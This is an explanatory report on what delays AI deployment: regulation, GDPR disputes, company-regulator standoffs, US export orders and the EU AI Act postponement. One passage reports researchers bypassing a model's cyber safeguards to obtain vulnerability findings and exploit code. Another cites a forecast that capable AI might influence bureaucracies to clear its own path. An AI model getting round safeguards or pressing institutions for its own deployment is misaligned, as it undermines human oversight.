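# How badly designed regulation, bureaucratic delay, war and economic crisis could slow AI deployment

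## The steps from AI capability to economic effect, and where delay enters

AI changes an economy only once people use it. A company may train a model that reads contracts as well as a lawyer, yet output and employment statistics can change little for years. Somebody first has to offer the model in a given country, find the chips and electricity to run it, get permission for the use, pay for it, and reorganize work around it. Badly designed regulation, slow public administration, war, financial crisis and weak demand can delay these steps without making the model less capable.

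Capability is what an AI system can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it. Deployment is putting a system into real use, from its release in a market to its use inside organisations. Diffusion is the spread of that use through firms, households and countries. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models drafted and human researchers checked, draws a similar distinction between the moment a capability exists, its operational deployment, and the start of change across society. It notes that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different things. It compares AI to electric power, which brought productivity gains across US manufacturing two to four decades after factories first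 adopted it. People disagree about whether a similar lag would be good or bad for AI.

### One insurance claim, followed through the chain

An insurer might want AI to handle claims for damaged cars. A customer sends photographs of a dented door and a short description of the accident. The system checks them against the policy, estimates the repair cost, and then either pays the claim or passes it to a person. The following steps have to happen before the insurer can use such a system and before its use raises output.

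| Step | In the insurer's case | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer trains a model that understands photographs and policy documents | Investors withdraw; chips run short |
| Release | The developer offers the model in the insurer's country | Rules make release costly or legally uncertain |
| Computing power | A data centre runs the model for the insurer | Slow permits and grid connections; war that cuts off chips, energy or sites; lenders who stop financing construction |
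| Product | A software firm turns the model into a claims tool and links it to the insurer's records | Technical standards arrive late; funding dries up |
| Permission | The supervisor, or the insurer's own lawyers, accept the use | Rules on automated decisions; a slow authority |
| Adoption | The insurer buys the tool and staff begin to use it | A weak economy; tight budgets |
| Reorganisation | The insurer rebuilds the claims department around the tool, and each employee settles more claims | Old software, habits and job rules; too little demand for the extra output |

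Computing power here means the installed stock of AI chips and the data centres that run them. A grid connection is the process in which a network operator studies and approves a new power plant or large electricity user and connects it to the grid.

Economic trouble can cause delay at both the first and last steps in the table. A financial crisis can stop the loans that pay for chips and buildings. A weak economy can lead an insurer short of premium income to postpone its AI project until next year, even though the data centre is ready. War causes delay mainly by disrupting the supply of computing power, which can affect insurers far from any fighting because so many data centres depend on the same few chip factories.

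The last two rows take a long time even in peace and prosperity. Nomura and Tatsumi (2026), in *AI Deployment and Productivity*, write that firms have to connect AI with fragmented old software, then redesign approval procedures, the handling of exceptions and human oversight. The insurer, for example, has to decide who signs when the photograph shows rust older than the accident, and what to do about policies that exist only in a database nobody has touched in twenty years. The staff and consultants who do this work cost money, which offsets part of the gain. Nomura and Tatsumi explain how these delays and costs arise but offer no measurements, and Tatsumi works for Accenture, a consultancy that sells this kind of help. Still, *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), which looks at why firms cannot move AI agents from experiment into production, draws on earlier studies that list similar obstacles,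 namely old systems, unclear accountability and missing governance for software that acts on its own.

These steps take much longer in some fields than in others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while diagnostic systems that already match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years to reach ordinary clinics. Developers could install a coding assistant themselves and see at once whether the code ran, whereas an insurer may not learn for months that it has paid a false claim.

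The best-known argument that the final step is slow comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They draw on the economic historian Paul David's work on electrification. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with a motor until they also redesigned the whole building around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained. On this view, an insurer that adds an AI tool to an unchanged claims department would also gain little.

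### How delays combine

The total time depends on which steps must wait for others to finish. Suppose, for illustration, that release takes three months, permission nine, building the product six and reorganisation eighteen. If each step starts only when the previous one ends, the insurer waits 36 months. If the software firm builds the product while the supervisor is still deciding whether to permit its use, the wait falls to 30 months, because only the longest of the steps that run in parallel adds to the total.

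In that second arrangement, release and reorganisation still run in sequence with the rest, so a month saved on either is a month off the total. Permission and product work overlap, however, and permission is the bottleneck because it takes longer. The insurer would start no sooner if the software firm finished in two months instead of six. For the same reason, adding up the months of delay caused by regulation, war and bad administration overstates the total when those delays overlap. A data centre that waits two years for its grid connection and, over the same two years, for chips from a factory in a war zone opens two years late, not four. If the chips arrive early, it still opens two years late. A government can therefore remove one obstacle and see little or no change, because another of similar length overlapped with it.

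Uncertainty makes the delay worse because it leads firms to take steps one after another that they could take at the same time. The insurer could rebuild its claims department while the supervisor deliberates. But retraining two hundred people is hard to undo, so if the supervisor may refuse, the insurer gains by postponing the investment until it knows the answer (the "value of waiting"). A nine-month review with a predictable outcome can therefore cause less delay than a six-month review that might go either way, because with the predictable review the insurer can start reorganising on the first day.

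Some steps in the chain repeat, and a delay in one of them recurs each time. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that AI products improve through use, and that where errors have serious consequences, a developer can expand use only a little in each round. Much of what a product has to learn is unwritten knowledge inside particular organisations, so some of the learning has to happen again in each of them. If the supervisor takes six months to approve a claims tool, a single approval adds six months of delay. Approving four successive versions adds two years if the developer needs live experience with each version to build the next.

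### A bound on the gains

Delay concerns when the gains arrive. Their size depends on how much of the work AI can reach, and here a short piece of arithmetic is useful. Part of claims work resists acceleration: the visit to a garage, the call to an injured driver, a signature that the law reserves for a person. Let *s* be the share of working time that nobody can speed up, and let the rest go *k* times faster. Work that used to take one hour now takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* hours, so output per hour rises by a factor of

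1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI works *k* = 10 times as fast as people and a share *s* = 0.3 of the work is out of its reach, what used to take an hour takes 0.37 of an hour, and output per hour rises 2.7-fold. If rules keep another fifth of the work out of AI's reach, *s* becomes 0.5 and the gain falls to 1.8-fold. Better models would recover little of that loss, because with half the work out of reach even an infinitely fast system would only double output. At *s* = 0.3, making the AI 100 times as fast as people instead of 10 raises the gain from 2.7-fold to 3.3-fold, while opening another tenth of the work to AI at the original speed raises it to 3.6-fold.

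The formula assumes that every claim needs the same mix of tasks, even when some become cheaper, but real firms change the mix. The insurer might ask for twenty photographs and a video and send an inspector to far fewer garages, which lowers *s*. The mix can also shift the wrong way. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that competition in law and some other fields is so strong that AI's productivity gains feed an arms race. A driver whose lawyer also has AI may contest every refusal at length, and the insurer then needs more hours per claim. In a related discussion on a *Lawfare* podcast (Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues, 2026), the guests, Curl and Narayanan, blame the structure of the legal profession for keeping AI from making legal services much cheaper soon.

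The formula gives output per hour, which can rise without raising total output. Handling insurance claims faster does not increase the number of claims, so total output rises only if the staff it frees find other useful work, and in a recession they may not.

The same reasoning applies to whole economies. In *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026), an Oxford researcher argues that AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up roughly 20 percent of the US and British economies, and that this would raise total output by only 20 percent. That estimate assumes customers will buy twice as much manufacturing, law and banking. If they instead want more of everything in the old proportions, workers have to move into care homes and building sites, and the gain is smaller. The formula with *s* = 0.8 and *k* = 2 gives 11 percent. Both estimates assume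 that AI will hardly affect care, construction and hospitality, which the article asserts without showing.

### What makes a regulation badly designed

A rule can lengthen the chain or raise *s* and still be a good rule, because AI may do the task in question dangerously. Call a regulation badly designed when it causes delay or cost that buys no protection. Five signs let an outsider check for this without first settling how dangerous AI is:

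- Duties apply before the means of compliance exist. The law already binds the insurer while a standards body is still writing the document that explains how to test a claims system.
- Nobody can tell how the authority will interpret the text. If the law restricts "fully automated" decisions, it may be anyone's guess whether a clerk who approves two hundred files an hour has made a human decision.
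- Several authorities review the same thing. The insurance supervisor and the data protection authority each demand a risk assessment of the same tool, one after the other.
- The authority has no deadline, so the insurer cannot plan the later steps and holds them back.
- Compliance has a high fixed cost, which weighs most on small firms. A bill of €300,000 comes to 30 cents a claim for an insurer with a million claims a year and €30 for one with ten thousand.

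Narayanan and Kapoor add two faults in regulation that take more judgement to spot. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" imposes the same duties on scanning a paper form as on refusing a payment, although risk varies more between tasks within the industry than between industries. A law may also give the developer of a general model duties that only the insurer can carry out, because the developer cannot foresee every use.

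Careful outside testing can catch failures that a developer's own tests miss. Epic, a maker of medical record software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's internal validation, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing the model had been drawing on information from after the diagnosis. Requiring a test on other hospitals' patients before sale would have delayed the tool by months, but could have exposed the problem. If the authority running such tests had no deadline, the requirement would still be sound but the procedure would be badly designed, and it could be fixed without changing the requirement.

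Removing all rules would not give the fastest deployment either. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a 2000 US law made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped online commerce, and that use of small drones grew quickly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear requirements in 2016. An insurer that does not know who is liable for a wrong refusal may delay deploying AI.

People claim that existing AI rules are too heavy with more confidence than the evidence supports. Narayanan and Kapoor call the worry about "runaway bureaucracy" credible, but they cite a newspaper report and an opinion article for it, not a measurement. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they attribute part of the problem to the state itself, arguing that decades of accumulating veto points and procedural requirements have hobbled the American government's capacity to act at all. That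 would slow government efforts to speed up AI as much as efforts to restrain it.

### Decades or years

How much any single delay matters depends on how long the whole process would take without it, and two camps disagree widely about that.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to unfold over decades, as those of electricity and computers did. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* give causes of delay at every stage. Researchers who crowd around the same popular ideas slow the invention of methods, and the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably slows products. Learning curves and safety concerns slow early adoption, and organisations, laws and norms slow everything after that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast, and have said that readers who warmed to the thesis after a disappointing model release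 misunderstood it. They would still call AI "normal" if it brought a transformation as large as the industrial revolution.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is the fullest reply. The group earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly. In its view, Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying sepsis software, when the boldest users set the pace and can start using a chatbot without a purchasing committee. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The group is also less concerned with insurers than with AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, which it expects to adopt AI first and with the largest consequences.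 It accepts that factories and robots face higher barriers, but thinks they can be overcome. Anthropic (2025), an AI developer with an interest in the matter, likewise reports that AI reached a level of adoption in two years that took the internet about five, but adds that firms will need time to restructure before they get the full benefit.

Much of this dispute is about what to count. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, twice the share that personal computers reached in three years. The same survey put that use at between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. By the formula above, even infinitely fast AI in 3.5 percent of hours could raise output by no more than 3.6 percent. They also note that only about 12 percent of doctors in a 2024 survey had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. That is far below 76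 percent because the answer depends so much on the question. Headcounts have kept rising without settling the dispute. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use in the US at 62 percent in May 2026. That November, Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told an audience of historians that people are taking up the technology in "the most normal way imaginable".

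Both camps can be right about the claims department. A clerk who pastes a customer's letter into a chatbot has adopted AI without asking anybody, and a survey will count her as a user. But the insurer cannot let the system pay claims by itself until it has connected the records, settled who is liable and reorganized the department. The clerk's use of the chatbot speeds up a small part of the work and leaves *s* nearly unchanged. Ordinary growth and employment figures in 2026 do not refute the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which the effects appear in the laboratories first and reach the wider economy later.

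It remains disputed whether very capable AI could remove the obstacles to its own deployment. The AI Futures Project expects that it could, once laboratories have systems far beyond human ability, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Sarma and colleagues also allow that capable systems might speed their own deployment, and advise governments not to assume that the old gaps between capability and deployment will last. A capable system could convert the insurer's old database over a weekend and draft its permit application in an hour, but the application would still wait in the same queue unless the authority let AI do some of the reading. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI lie outside the systems, and should, so better technical design cannot remove them. Part of the dispute is therefore about what governments and firms will choose to permit. Narayanan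 and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems build ever better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeated in July that their framework holds unless some such break occurs, and added that no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

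## AI models released late or withheld in the EU and the UK

AI developers decide market by market when to release a model. Europeans have at times waited weeks or months for models that Americans were already using, and some models never reached them. The main evidence on how often this happens is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The study attributes most of the delays to data protection law.

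### What GovAI counted

The researchers listed 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later than the US, or not at all, and searched public sources for the most likely main cause in each case. They call these attributions tentative, and they do not claim that regulation was the only cause where they name it as the main one.

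About 11 percent of the releases reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7 percent for the UK. These shares amount to about 41 and 26 releases, which together make up nearly all of the 68 cases whose causes the researchers assessed, so a model late or withheld in both markets apparently counts twice. The researchers judged regulation to be the main cause in 56 cases and blamed something else in nine, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. If regulation caused the same share of cases in both markets, it delayed or blocked about one release in eleven in the EU and one in seventeen in the UK.

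Meta had the highest rate, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. Delays became rarer over time across the four companies, and in the first five months of 2026 the researchers found no publicly released model that came late to either market. They suggest this is because the companies have built up compliance departments and now want to sell everywhere, and because regulators have explained more of what the law requires. In those same months, though, developers released several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations.

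### Why personal data holds up a release

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since 2018, and the UK kept almost the same text when it left. It requires a company to have a legal ground for every use it makes of information about an identifiable person. Web pages and social media posts are full of such information, and a developer that trains on them cannot ask millions of people for consent, so it usually relies on a ground called "legitimate interests". To use this ground, the company must have a real and lawful aim and need the data to achieve it, and the aim must outweigh the interests of the people concerned. The company must also tell those people what it is doing, let them object, and correct or delete their data on request. A serious breach can lead to a fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

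Lawmakers wrote these duties with databases in mind. A company can delete a customer's row from a table, but it cannot easily delete her from a trained model, because training adjusts billions of numbers and none of them corresponds to a single customer. It was therefore unclear whether a model itself contains personal data, which would give everyone who runs it duties under the GDPR. It was also unclear whether a firm may use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, a 2025 paper, argues that EU rules overstate the privacy risk of a trained model by treating it as about as great as the risk of publishing the training data. It also argues that the measures used to reduce this risk make training more expensive and models less accurate.

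Regulators took more than two years to answer such questions. Italy's data protection authority acted first, in March 2023, accusing OpenAI of collecting personal data unlawfully and of having no system to check users' ages (Kikuchi 2024, *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*). OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users and reopened it about a month later, saying it had "addressed or clarified" the issues. Authorities in other countries could have reached a different view, so the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, began work on a common interpretation of the law.

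*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) lists Google, Meta, X and LinkedIn as having delayed or suspended launches of generative AI in the EU during 2024 because of regulators' inquiries into their training practices. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, but left national authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. In April 2025 it published practical guidance on privacy risks in language models, which King & Spalding's *EU UK AI Round Up July 2025* (2025) summarises. Also in April, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI code delayed until August*, the Irish regulator announced an investigation into how X used people's posts to train its Grok models.

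GovAI found that images, audio and live video faced greater barriers than text. The GDPR may explain this. Developers can filter many names and telephone numbers out of text, but a face or voice identifies a person by itself. A photograph can also reveal an illness or a religion, and people in the background have not consented to its use. If software uses a face or voice to identify someone, the law treats the data as biometric and applies stricter conditions. Live video raises the problem again during use, whenever somebody points a phone at a busy street.

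Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, let developers based in the EU use the text-only versions but not the ones that could read images. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's Advanced Voice mode to paying users in the EU on 22 October 2024, months after users in the US and the UK had it, according to TechRadar's *Finally, Europe can use ChatGPT Advanced Voice mode without a VPN*. ChatGPT's live video and screen sharing started in the US that December and reached the EU the next year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unlocks video and screen sharing for ChatGPT in Europe*.

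### Similar laws, different delays

The EU had more delays than the UK, although their data protection laws are nearly the same. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the rules apply.

Meta's plan to train AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users was delayed longer in the EU than in the UK. Meta paused the plan in both places in June 2024 after the Irish and British regulators raised concerns. About three months later, in September, it announced that it would go ahead in the UK, but it did not begin in the EU until the end of May 2025, after a pause of about eleven months. In the UK Meta dealt with a single regulator. In the EU the Irish authority leads on Meta, whose European headquarters are in Dublin, but other national authorities have a say, and the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection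 Board for a common opinion before letting the matter proceed.

Language may explain some of the fifteen or so extra cases in the EU, since a developer can launch in Britain with an English product, while the EU has 24 official languages. But GovAI attributed only nine cases to non-regulatory causes of any kind. Even if all nine were in the EU, about six of the extra cases would remain.

The EU waited for AI models more often than the UK did, even though it has more than six times as many people, which gives developers more reason to accept its demands. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, warns that the UK is small enough for companies to leave rather than comply with rules they do not already meet elsewhere.

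### Withholding a product to press a regulator

GovAI had to infer causes from public sources, which often repeat a company's own explanation for holding back a product. A company may blame EU regulation rather than admit that its product was late, and may also hold a product back on purpose so that disappointed customers will complain to their governments.

The evidence does not always support companies' explanations for delayed launches. In November 2024, a review by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed the law cited for each company's delays: the Digital Markets Act for Apple, the EU AI Act for OpenAI and the GDPR for Meta. However, GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model in its data, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025.

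Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, is the clearest case of a standoff between a company and EU regulators. In June 2026 Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* announced that the assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU. The Digital Markets Act obliges the largest platforms to give rivals access to their systems, and Apple said EU regulators had rejected all its proposals for supporting other assistants safely. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that each side holds the other responsible. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg thinks Apple is holding back Siri AI to put pressure on the European Commission, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Těšíte se na Siri AI?*. He said the wait would be about five months at best.

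British iPhone owners got Siri AI in September, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. The UK is outside the Digital Markets Act. In November Siri AI was still missing from iPhones in the EU, according to the German report *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*, because Apple and the EU are arguing over how much access Apple must give competing assistants. Data protection cannot be the obstacle, because Apple offers Siri AI on Macs in the EU, where the GDPR applies just as it does on phones. The evidence is equally consistent with Apple being unable to meet the access rule safely and with Apple preferring not to meet it. EU users wait in either case, but if Apple is bargaining, relaxing the rule would reward it for making them wait.

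Meta's record is just as hard to interpret. Meta trains on its own users' posts, which exposes it to the GDPR more than most developers, and it lost little revenue by withholding the Llama models from Europe because it gave them away. Both facts would raise its rate of late and withheld releases. The trend over time is better evidence against the general explanation that developers withheld models to force a change in EU law, because late and withheld models had disappeared from GovAI's count by early 2026, before the law had changed. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the European Parliament was still considering the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to make data rules more workable for AI.

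GovAI's count covers models but not the assistants built on them, which were delayed in the EU in autumn 2026. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reported in October that Siri AI, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots (assistants that work on tasks in the background) had all launched in the US but largely not in the EU. According to Schock's *OpenAI Dots* (2026), OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September and opened them to Europe on 2 December, 64 days later.

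The UK and Switzerland also had to wait for dots, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), although neither is subject to the Digital Markets Act. Data protection law, which is similar in the EU, the UK and Switzerland, could explain the delay, as could an ordinary staged launch. OpenAI also stages launches in ways that aren't specific to Europe. In October, for example, it limited a trial that let people text their dot to Pro subscribers in the US, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

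### What the waiting cost

The share of releases that came late does not measure how much Europeans lost, because it counts a minor variant the same as a flagship model and a week's delay the same as a year's. GovAI therefore also used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, to check whether people in the EU or the UK ever lacked the best model of the day. This never happened in the UK, but it happened in the EU with Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic released the model on 4 March 2024, and Europeans could not use it in Anthropic's web app until 14 May, 71 days later.

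Developers in the EU had access from the first day through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call a model. An insurer whose supplier was building a claims tool on Claude 3 Opus would have lost no time. A clerk who wanted to paste a customer's letter into the app would have had to wait ten weeks or use ChatGPT, which was available throughout. The wait was short compared with the eighteen months that the insurer might need to reorganise its claims department, and it did not hold up the reorganisation.

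Other delays had no such workaround. Companies in the EU could not lawfully build on the image-reading Llama models, and an iPhone owner in Lyon cannot get Siri AI through an API. A European software firm that has seen one version of a model withheld also has reason to doubt that it will get the next, so it may build on a weaker model or put off building, which a count of late releases would not show. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

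Some of the delay also improved protection for users, because the Irish regulator obtained clearer notices and an easier objection form before Meta began training in the EU. Regulators could have demanded these changes in 2023 if they had agreed by then on what the law required, so the slow procedure seems more badly designed than the duties themselves.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

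In June 2026 a US government order interrupted access to a leading model for everyone, including Europeans. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to immediately suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

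National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The order was compulsory and came after the models' release. Ten days earlier, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models before release, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

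The US government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same flaws. It wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Most of what is public about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down its seriousness.

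Anthropic then trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the licence requirement in a letter, quoted by 9to5Mac, which says Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

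For European businesses, these 19 days were in one respect worse than the 71 days without the Claude 3 Opus app, because they lost API access too. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few firms can have depended on it. The same order against a year-old model would have broken working products. A GovAI study published while the order was still in force suggested that US national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

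The US has since dropped its general export control on AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule effective from 19 November removed it along with the rest of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had already said it would not enforce. The June order concerned one company and two models, so removing the general control may not prevent a similar order.

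## The EU's high-risk AI rules, postponed before they applied

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems that companies build on AI models for sensitive uses, such as software that sorts job applications, rather than to the release of the models themselves. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a new law that took effect six days earlier postponed them by sixteen months. The technical standards that explain how to comply were unfinished, and many countries had been late in naming the authorities that check compliance.

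### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

An annex to the Act lists sensitive uses, including biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit, life and health insurance, and law enforcement. A system built for one of these uses is a "stand-alone" high-risk system. AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy, is also high-risk if product law already requires an outside assessment. The insurer's car claims tool is not on the list, but software the insurer uses to price life insurance or sort job applications is. The Commission has estimated that no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications are high-risk.

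Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the provider must control the quality of its data, document the system, keep records, inform users, make human oversight possible, and achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and security. Before selling the system, it must also complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets these requirements. For most listed uses, the provider does this itself. For biometric systems, it needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it follows harmonised standards. AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment that the product already needs.

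The Act states these requirements in general terms. It does not say, for example, how accurate software that sorts job applications must be, or on whose applications the provider should test it. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply this detail. If a provider follows these European technical standards, its system is legally presumed to comply. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations, write the standards at the Commission's request. A provider may prove compliance some other way, but it then has to persuade the authorities without that presumption.

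Each member state has to name authorities that inspect systems on the market and approve notified bodies. If a country names them late, its notified bodies are delayed too. Without standards, a maker of face recognition software needed a notified body, but nobody could approve one until the country had named its authority.

### Why the standards and authorities were late

| Step | Date first set | What happened |
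|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC deliver the standards | April 2025 | They later aimed for the end of 2026 |
| Member states name their authorities | 2 August 2025 | Many missed the date |
| Duties begin for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties begin for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The original schedule was sensible, since it gave providers more than a year to apply the standards before the duties began. But the deadline for the standards was only part of a request, while the Act itself set the starting date for the duties. When the standards were delayed, that date stayed the same, because only a new law could change it.

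The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides for officials from the member states, gives the CEN and CENELEC committee's reasons for the delay in drafting the standards. The standards are technically complex and the first of their kind. Representatives of companies, researchers, consumers and campaign groups from more than 20 countries have to agree on the content, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, says the hundreds of experts involved also argued over working methods and who could take part.

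The Commission also contributed to the delay. It requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and updated the request to match the final text only in June 2025. The slides give the new deadline as August 2026, the month the duties were to begin, but the Commission's staff wrote that CEN and CENELEC had missed a deadline of 31 August 2025. The Act allows the Commission to issue its own specifications instead, and in April 2025 a spokesman told Euronews (2025) that it might consider temporary alternatives. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed postponing the duties, listed twelve sets of guidelines that the Commission was still preparing, including one on which systems count as high-risk.

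In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote. Comments from the consultation would then go into the next version, and work on it would start at once. A provider might therefore design its system around one version and soon have to revise it for the next. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that the faster process could undermine consensus.

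Member states blamed a lack of money and staff. They told the Commission that few people can oversee AI and that private companies compete to hire them.

### How the EU moved the dates

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards. Once it confirmed that standards or other adequate tools were available, the duties would begin six months later for listed uses and twelve months later for AI in products. Without that confirmation, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

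Businesses disagreed about whether the start of the duties should depend on the standards being ready, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted this link, while CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates. In March 2026 the member states' governments and the Parliament's committees both chose to fix the dates at the latest ones in the Commission's proposal, so the duties could no longer begin earlier if the standards were ready.

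The Parliament and the governments reached agreement on 7 May 2026, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, a guide for IT teams. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. For eight months, companies had not known whether to prepare for the August 2026 deadline, and those that did prepare spent the money earlier than they needed to.

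A fixed date is easier to plan around, but the duties will still begin on that date whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards arrive at the end of 2026, providers of listed systems will have eleven months to apply them, less than the original timetable allowed. A standard also creates a presumption of compliance only after the Official Journal has published a reference to it, which takes more time. If the standards slip by another year, the duties will begin without them.

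The new law also removes some overlap between the AI Act and product laws. Machinery with AI in it will mostly follow machinery law alone, and by August 2027 the Commission must decide where other product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does. Other parts of the Act kept their dates, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* sets out. For example, since 2 August 2026, providers of new chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

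### Why an unsettled rule can delay a project

A software firm is deciding whether to build a tool that sorts job applications. The project costs 100, which the firm cannot get back. If the final standard accepts the test records the firm already keeps, the tool will return 150. If it requires new data and more testing, the tool will return 60. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the firm will know in a year which it faces.

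If the firm invests now, the average result is

½ × 150 + ½ × 60 − 100 = 5.

If it waits a year and invests only if the rule is favourable, the result at a discount rate of 10 percent is

½ × (150 − 100) / 1.1 ≈ 23.

Waiting is worth more than four times as much as starting now, because the firm avoids a loss of 40 in the bad case. So it builds nothing for a year, although the project would make money on average. If a settled rule guaranteed the average return of 105, the firm would gain 5 by starting now and 4.5 by starting next year, so it would start now, which shows that uncertainty alone causes the delay. Even a costly rule that cut the return to 120 would cause no delay if it were settled, because the firm would still gain most by starting at once.

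The result assumes that the firm could not sell an unwanted tool for the full 100. If it could, investing now would be worth 25 and it would have no reason to wait. The result also assumes that rivals would not win over its customers during the year. If they did, waiting would be worth less, though the favourable return would have to fall from 150 to below 111 before investing now became the better choice. A firm racing for a market may therefore invest where a firm without close rivals would wait.

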